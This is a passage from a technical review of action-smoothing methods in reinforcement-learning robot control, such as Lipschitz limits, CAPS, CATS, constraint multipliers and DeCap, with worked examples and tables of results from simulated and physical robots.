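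A policy with a Lipschitz constant of 10 cannot make this jump, because changing the action by 2 takes a distance of at least 2/10 = 0.2 metres. The closest match is a = 10x, cut off at −1 and +1, which moves at less than full speed throughout a band 0.2 metres wide and does not move sideways on the centre line.

Say the robot must be 0.5 metres from the centre line to clear the post, and has 0.6 seconds to get there. The best policy always succeeds. Under the limited policy, a robot that starts at distance x₀ from the line is at distance x₀e^(10t) after t seconds, while it remains inside the band. If it starts within 1.35 centimetres of the line, it moves away too slowly and hits the post. The table gives the share of runs that end in a collision when starting positions are spread evenly up to one metre either side of the line.

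| Lipschitz constant | Width of the band (metres) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.00002% |

No finite constant brings the share to zero. A continuous policy that moves left on one side and right on the other must go straight somewhere in between, and a robot that starts there drives into the post.

### Why a smooth policy can still be nearly optimal

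The collisions become extremely rare as the constant grows, and a similar result holds for a much broader class of systems. Pradhan and Yüksel (2024) study systems whose state drifts in a direction that depends on the action while random noise continually disturbs it. In *Near Optimality of Lipschitz and Smooth Policies in Controlled Diffusions*, they prove that for any ε > 0, some Lipschitz policy has an expected cost within ε of the lowest possible.

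Their proof compares policies by their averages over regions of the state space instead of their actions at single points. By this measure, a steep ramp across a narrow band is close to a jump, and Lipschitz policies can come as close as desired to any policy. The expected cost varies continuously with the policy in this sense, so a close enough policy has nearly the same cost. The result assumes the noise pushes the state in every direction. A robot with such noise would soon drift off the centre line, so its behaviour exactly on the line would matter little.

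In *Neural feedback approximation for stochastic control with degenerate diffusions*, Bokanowski, Chassagneux and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and include systems with no noise. They divide time into steps and average the loss over random starting states. In the post example, the average loss likewise approaches zero as the constant grows, even though one starting point always fails.

Neither result fixes the Lipschitz constant in advance. Bokanowski and colleagues note that when the best action jumps, a smaller ε may require an ever larger constant, but they do not calculate how large. Their bound on the loss of a trained network also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the constant. An engineer smoothing a particular robot's movements has to start with a fixed limit on sensitivity, set by the hardware, and the theorems do not show how much performance will be lost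 by meeting it.

Moderate smoothing sometimes raises the return, as CAPS did on Ant with all four algorithms. Training rarely finds the best policy, so a penalty that steers it away from jittery policies can improve the result even if the penalty also rules out the best policy.

### CATS: penalising change along the path only

If broad restrictions lower the return, a penalty that covers fewer directions should lower it less. Ahn and colleagues test this with CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness), which drops the spatial term from CAPS, squares the temporal term and increases its coefficient during training.

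Like the temporal term in CAPS, this penalty depends on J(s_{t+1} − s_t), so it limits the policy Jacobian J only in the direction the state just moved. If the drone with weights of 3 and 4 sinks by 0.1 while its lamp looks just as bright, its thrust changes by 0.3 and the squared penalty is 0.09. The lamp's weight of 4 does not contribute.

The apparent weakness is sensor noise. If each observation is the true state plus an error e, the action changes at the rate

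da/dt = J ds/dt + J de/dt

The errors can point in any direction, including directions the temporal penalty does not cover. This is why earlier methods, such as CAPS, added a spatial term.

#### Actions in states that lead to the same place

Ahn and colleagues show that the temporal penalty also has a spatial effect. If two states, u and v, can both lead to the same next state s′, the penalty pulls their actions towards the action in s′, and so towards each other.

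To make this precise, let μ be the policy's mean action and define two averages:

- L_T is the average of ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖² over all transitions from a state s to a next state s′.
- L_S is the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖², where u and v are two independent draws from the states that could have preceded a randomly chosen s′.

The result is that L_S ≤ 2L_T. To prove it, fix s′ and let m be the average of μ(u) over the states that lead to it. The average squared distance from μ(s′) then splits into two parts:

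average of ‖μ(u) − μ(s′)‖² = average of ‖μ(u) − m‖² + ‖m − μ(s′)‖²

For independent draws, the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² is twice the average of ‖μ(u) − m‖². The left side is therefore half the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² plus a nonnegative term. Averaging over s′ gives L_T ≥ L_S/2.

For example, suppose s′ has two equally likely predecessors with actions 0 and 1, and its own action is 0.5. Both predecessors' actions differ from its action by 0.5, so L_T is 0.25. Two independent draws pick different predecessors half the time, so L_S is 0.5, which is exactly at the limit.

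The bound covers only states that share a possible next state. If every state had a single possible predecessor, u and v would always be the same state, and the bound would not apply to neighbouring states. Ahn and colleagues therefore hypothesise that nearby states often share possible next states. Random actions during training make this overlap more likely because they widen the range of states that can follow. But like ASAP, the penalty does not cover changes that never occur in training, such as the drone's lamp going out.

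To check the effect, the researchers recorded 10,000 episodes per policy and compared the actions taken in states from different episodes that led to almost the same next state. They used the four closest matches for each next state in the following results. With PPO, CATS reduced the average squared difference between actions from 0.384 to 0.006 on Hopper and from 0.535 to 0.038 on Walker.

#### A coefficient that rises during training

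The full loss is

total loss = task loss + (k/K) λ L_T

where k is the number of steps the agent has taken so far and K is the total for the training run. The coefficient starts at zero and rises in a straight line to λ. Only the final policy has to be smooth, and a strong penalty at the start could keep the agent from discovering actions that earn high rewards. Ahn and colleagues considered schedules that adapt to the agent's progress, but these require a rule for balancing return against smoothness and may not end at the desired strength.

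CATS adds one hyperparameter, λ. It lengthened PPO training on Walker by 19.8%, compared with 28.6% to 83.5% for the other methods they timed.

#### Results on five simulated tasks

Ahn and colleagues trained ten agents for each combination of task and algorithm. The table shows averages without a penalty and then with CATS. A lower smoothness score means smoother actions.

| Task | Return, PPO | Smoothness score, PPO | Return, SAC | Smoothness score, SAC |
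|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,411 → 2,973 | 1.46 → 0.13 | 3,656 → 4,251 | 2.29 → 0.56 |
| Hopper | 2,658 → 3,002 | 1.16 → 0.22 | 2,656 → 3,046 | 1.51 → 0.26 |
| Lunar lander | 221 → 227 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 276 → 278 | 0.42 → 0.20 |
| Pendulum | −218 → −184 | 0.47 → 0.34 | −149 → −149 | 0.98 → 0.29 |
| Walker | 3,510 → 4,071 | 1.68 → 0.41 | 4,189 → 4,714 | 1.27 → 0.42 |

Across ten combinations of task and algorithm, CATS lowered the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by 63.2% on average, and the average return did not fall in any of them. CATS produced smoother policies than CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS, ASAP and LipsNet++ in nine of the ten. On the lunar lander with PPO, LipsNet++ was smoother, but its return was only 135.

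The way the researchers chose settings favours CATS here. For CATS and LipsNet++, they picked the smoothest setting that kept the return within the baseline's margin of error, so a large fall in return was unlikely if such a setting existed. For the other four methods, they used settings from the ASAP paper, which were not tuned by this rule.

In a second, fairer experiment, Ahn and colleagues trained separate policies with the temporal term of CAPS alone, the spatial term alone and LipsNet++, raising each penalty until the policies reached similar smoothness scores. On Hopper and Walker, returns were similar under moderate smoothing, but under strong smoothing the temporal term preserved much more of the return than the other two methods. None of these policies used the rising coefficient, so this is good evidence that smoothing lowers returns less when it restricts fewer directions.

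#### Noisy observations

The table shows the return without noise and with the strongest noise tested, a random error of up to half of each input's usual standard deviation.

| Method | Hopper, PPO | Hopper, SAC | Walker, PPO | Walker, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,658 → 1,343 | 2,656 → 1,114 | 3,510 → 1,652 | 4,189 → 2,902 |
| CAPS | 2,440 → 1,500 | 2,856 → 1,063 | 3,626 → 2,398 | 4,651 → 3,082 |
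| LipsNet++ | 1,878 → 1,228 | 2,570 → 1,384 | 2,344 → 2,109 | 4,419 → 3,692 |
| CATS | 3,002 → 1,743 | 3,046 → 1,846 | 4,071 → 2,427 | 4,714 → 3,583 |

CATS had the highest return under the strongest noise in three of the four columns. With PPO, much of its lead over CAPS came from a higher starting return. CATS kept a smaller share of that return than CAPS did, at 58% against 61% on Hopper and 60% against 66% on Walker. CAPS also had smoother actions than CATS on Walker with PPO once the noise was strong, so an explicit spatial term may still help against large errors.

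The researchers also tried to widen the spatial effect of CATS by adding noise to the next state in the penalty. On the lunar lander and pendulum tasks, this made the policy less sensitive to noise but lowered the return.

#### The effect of raising the coefficient gradually

To isolate the schedule's effect, Ahn and colleagues trained agents with a constant coefficient of either λ or λ/2 (the average under CATS). The table gives two of the six combinations they tested.

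| Coefficient | Return, Ant with SAC | Smoothness score | Return, Walker with PPO | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.286 | 3,510 | 1.682 |
| λ/2 throughout | 3,129 | 0.532 | 3,777 | 0.459 |
| λ throughout | 2,572 | 0.290 | 3,188 | 0.342 |
| Rising from 0 to λ | 4,251 | 0.557 | 4,071 | 0.407 |

The rising coefficient gave a higher return than both constant ones in five of the six combinations, but the gain was clearly larger than the uncertainty only on Ant with SAC. A constant λ gave smoother actions in five of the six. On Ant with SAC it also cut the return by 30%, so a temporal penalty, too, can lower the return if it is strong from the start.

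#### Does a temporal term suffice?

On the physical robot arm, CATS stayed within 10 centimetres of 72.2% of targets, compared with 50% for CAPS. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, CATS succeeded on only 16.7%, although it had reached every target in simulation. In a second task, placing a cube, CATS succeeded in five of ten trials, CAPS in six and PPO in four. The researchers tested one policy per method, chosen for its success in simulation.

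The arm's smoothness score under CATS was almost the same on the real machine (0.105) as in simulation (0.106). In the drone tests by Mysore and colleagues, by contrast, the actions of policies trained with only a temporal term became far less smooth in flight. Their coefficient may have been too low, or vibration may have produced sensor readings that rarely follow one another in simulation. Ahn and colleagues did not fly a drone, so their results support leaving out the spatial term on tasks like theirs but do not overturn the earlier finding.

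### Evidence of too much smoothing

The clearest example of a large coefficient reducing task performance is a robot manipulation test in *Beyond Action Residuals* (Yu, Lei and colleagues, 2026). A simulated arm had to fit a square nut over a peg. The researchers froze a policy that had learned from human demonstrations, then trained a second policy by reinforcement learning to correct the first one's actions. They tested each version on the same 150 starting layouts and measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, in successful attempts.

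| Version | Success | Average jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 37.3% | 10.0 |
| With corrections | 90.7% | 32.3 |
| With corrections and a filter | 88.7–90.0% | 27.5–28.4 |
| With corrections and weak CAPS | 96.0% | 29.7 |
| With corrections and strong CAPS | 73.3% | 19.2 |
| Corrections to an internal representation | 98.7% | 19.7 |

Weak CAPS solved eight more layouts than the unsmoothed corrections, while strong CAPS solved 26 fewer. The strong setting multiplied the spatial coefficient by 50 and the temporal one by 10, and doubled the noise width, so it is unclear from this test which change caused the drop.

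The last row shows ZPRL, the researchers' own method. It corrects a short list of numbers inside the frozen policy, which then produces the actions. Its movements were almost as smooth as those under strong CAPS, although it used no smoothness penalty. Smooth movement was therefore compatible with success on this task, and the failures under strong CAPS came from how it smoothed the movements.

*Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (Singh and Singh, 2026) offers weaker evidence. Its agent adjusts a box drawn around an object in a photograph, and the reward penalises changes between successive adjustments. On new images from the Pascal VOC collection, the share of boxes with good overlap rose from 50.1% without the penalty to 51.5% with a coefficient of 0.1, then fell to 49.9% at 0.5 and rose slightly to 50.3% at 0.7.

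Aerial photographs gave a different pattern from this apparent rise and fall. On them, 0.1 was the worst coefficient for average precision, a broader measure of detection quality, and 0.7 was the best. Plain PPO had higher average precision than every penalised agent on both collections. In use, the agents made only 1.0 to 1.2 adjustments per image on average, so they seldom made the second adjustment that the penalty needs for a comparison. Small differences between coefficients may therefore have had causes other than the penalty.

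Some tasks need strong smoothing in one state and little in another. *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023) reports that CAPS made a small racing car too smooth to brake and steer through curves. The remedy was to multiply the CAPS penalties by

√(speed × reward)

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A car on a straight with values of 0.9 and 0.9 gets 90% of the penalty. If the values drop to 0.25 and 0.36 in a curve, it gets only 30% and can change its steering more freely.

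### Setting a limit instead of a coefficient

A coefficient has no physical meaning, and the right value changes whenever the designer rescales the reward. An alternative is to state how much change is acceptable and let the program find the coefficient. The task becomes to minimise the task loss subject to c ≤ ε, where c measures how much the action changes and ε is the limit. After each training step, the program updates the coefficient, now called a multiplier:

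λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − ε))

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is within it.

In the drone example with independent inputs, the smoothness penalty gives a Lipschitz constant of 5/(1 + λ). With a limit of 2.5, the multiplier settles at 1. If the designer then multiplies the task loss by 10, a fixed coefficient of 1 would let the Lipschitz constant rise to 4.5, whereas the multiplier would rise to 10 and keep the constant at 2.5.

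Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 2.5 raises the original task loss from 0 to 6.25, regardless of how the designer arrived at that constant.

Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, use this method for an aircraft controller that keeps learning in flight. They set the limit on how much an action can change per step from the maximum speed of the actuators. For example, if a tail fin turns at most 60 degrees per second and the controller acts 100 times a second, the limit is 0.6 degrees per step. In simulation, the controller oscillated less and tracked its target better with smoothing than without it. They assumed noise-free sensors, which favours a method that penalises only changes over time.

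The designer can also constrain performance. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes a method that minimises the penalty while keeping the task's success rate above a chosen minimum. This suits a designer who knows how well the robot has to perform but not how smooth it can be.

Automatic adjustment of the penalty multiplier can fail when the policy cannot meet the target. *ZAPS-DA* (2026) reports a test on a simulated car that used SAC and penalised the difference between each action and a smoothed version of it. The target for this difference was 0.01, and the multiplier was capped at 1. The multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole run, the difference levelled off at about 0.024, and the steering was no smoother than with plain SAC. Without a cap, the multiplier kept growing until the penalty overwhelmed the task loss and the agent stopped learning to earn rewards.

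#### Limits on a humanoid

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* also fixes limits in advance, but its method, DeCap, enforces them without a multiplier. It gives each time step a probability of ending the episode, which rises as the robot approaches a limit. Ending the episode forfeits all later rewards, so the agent learns to keep its distance. The objective is

average of Σ γᵗ r_t × (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δ_{t−1})

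where δ_k is the probability at step k. It is zero until a measured quantity reaches 70% of its limit. Between there and the limit, the probability is

p × [1 − (1 − u)²]

where u rises from 0 to 1 and p is 0.5 for the upper body and 0.25 for the lower body. At 85% of a limit, u is 0.5, so the probability is 37.5% for an arm joint. Beyond the limit, it rises further with the size of the violation.

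The arms have much tighter limits than the legs, which must react to uneven ground. For the upper body, the limits are 5 radians per second on the action's rate of change and 20 radians per second squared on joint acceleration. For the lower body, they are 20 and 600. Separate limits prevent the policy from compensating for jerky arms with smooth legs.

The table compares simulated policies on their return for following the requested velocity, their average velocity error and the share of time steps in which at least one joint exceeded its action-rate limit.

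| Method | Task return | Velocity error (m/s) | Over limit, upper body | Over limit, lower body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty on action changes | 39.02 | 0.28 | 6.20% | 6.80% |
| Same, plus penalty on second differences | 36.02 | 0.30 | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| LCP | 30.73 | 0.28 | 1.24% | 1.26% |
| DeCap | 35.00 | 0.30 | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| DeCap, steeper rise in probability | 34.50 | 0.38 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
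| DeCap, starting at 90% of the limit | 37.20 | 0.30 | 0.18% | 0.19% |
| DeCap, starting at 50% of the limit | 27.45 | 0.40 | 4.02% | 0.82% |

Standard DeCap's return was 10% lower than that of the highest-return policy, but it broke the limits far less often. Starting at 90% of the limit closed about half of that gap and slightly increased violations. Starting at 50% made training collapse, with a low return and many violations. DeCap therefore replaces the weights of the reward penalties with other settings that also need careful tuning.

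Comparing violation rates favours DeCap because it was the only method trained with these exact limits. CaT, a similar termination-based method, was given the loose leg limits for the arms too. The upper-body action rate is a fairer comparison. In simulation, it averaged 0.65 radians per second for DeCap and 1.72 for the policy with both reward penalties.

The difference carried over to a real Unitree G1. Over three runs on the same route, DeCap lowered the average upper-body action rate from 0.25 to 0.10, while the lower-body rate hardly changed (1.04 and 1.03). Carrying a 1.2-kilogram load in its right hand, the robot finished every run without help under DeCap but needed an operator to step in under the comparison policy.

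The researchers chose the limits by measuring how an ordinary policy moved, and used the same limits on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes. DeCap had the lowest rotation rates at the head, torso and wrist on all four, but on gravel and slopes the differences were small relative to the variation between trials. The researchers expect that robots with different motors may need new limits.
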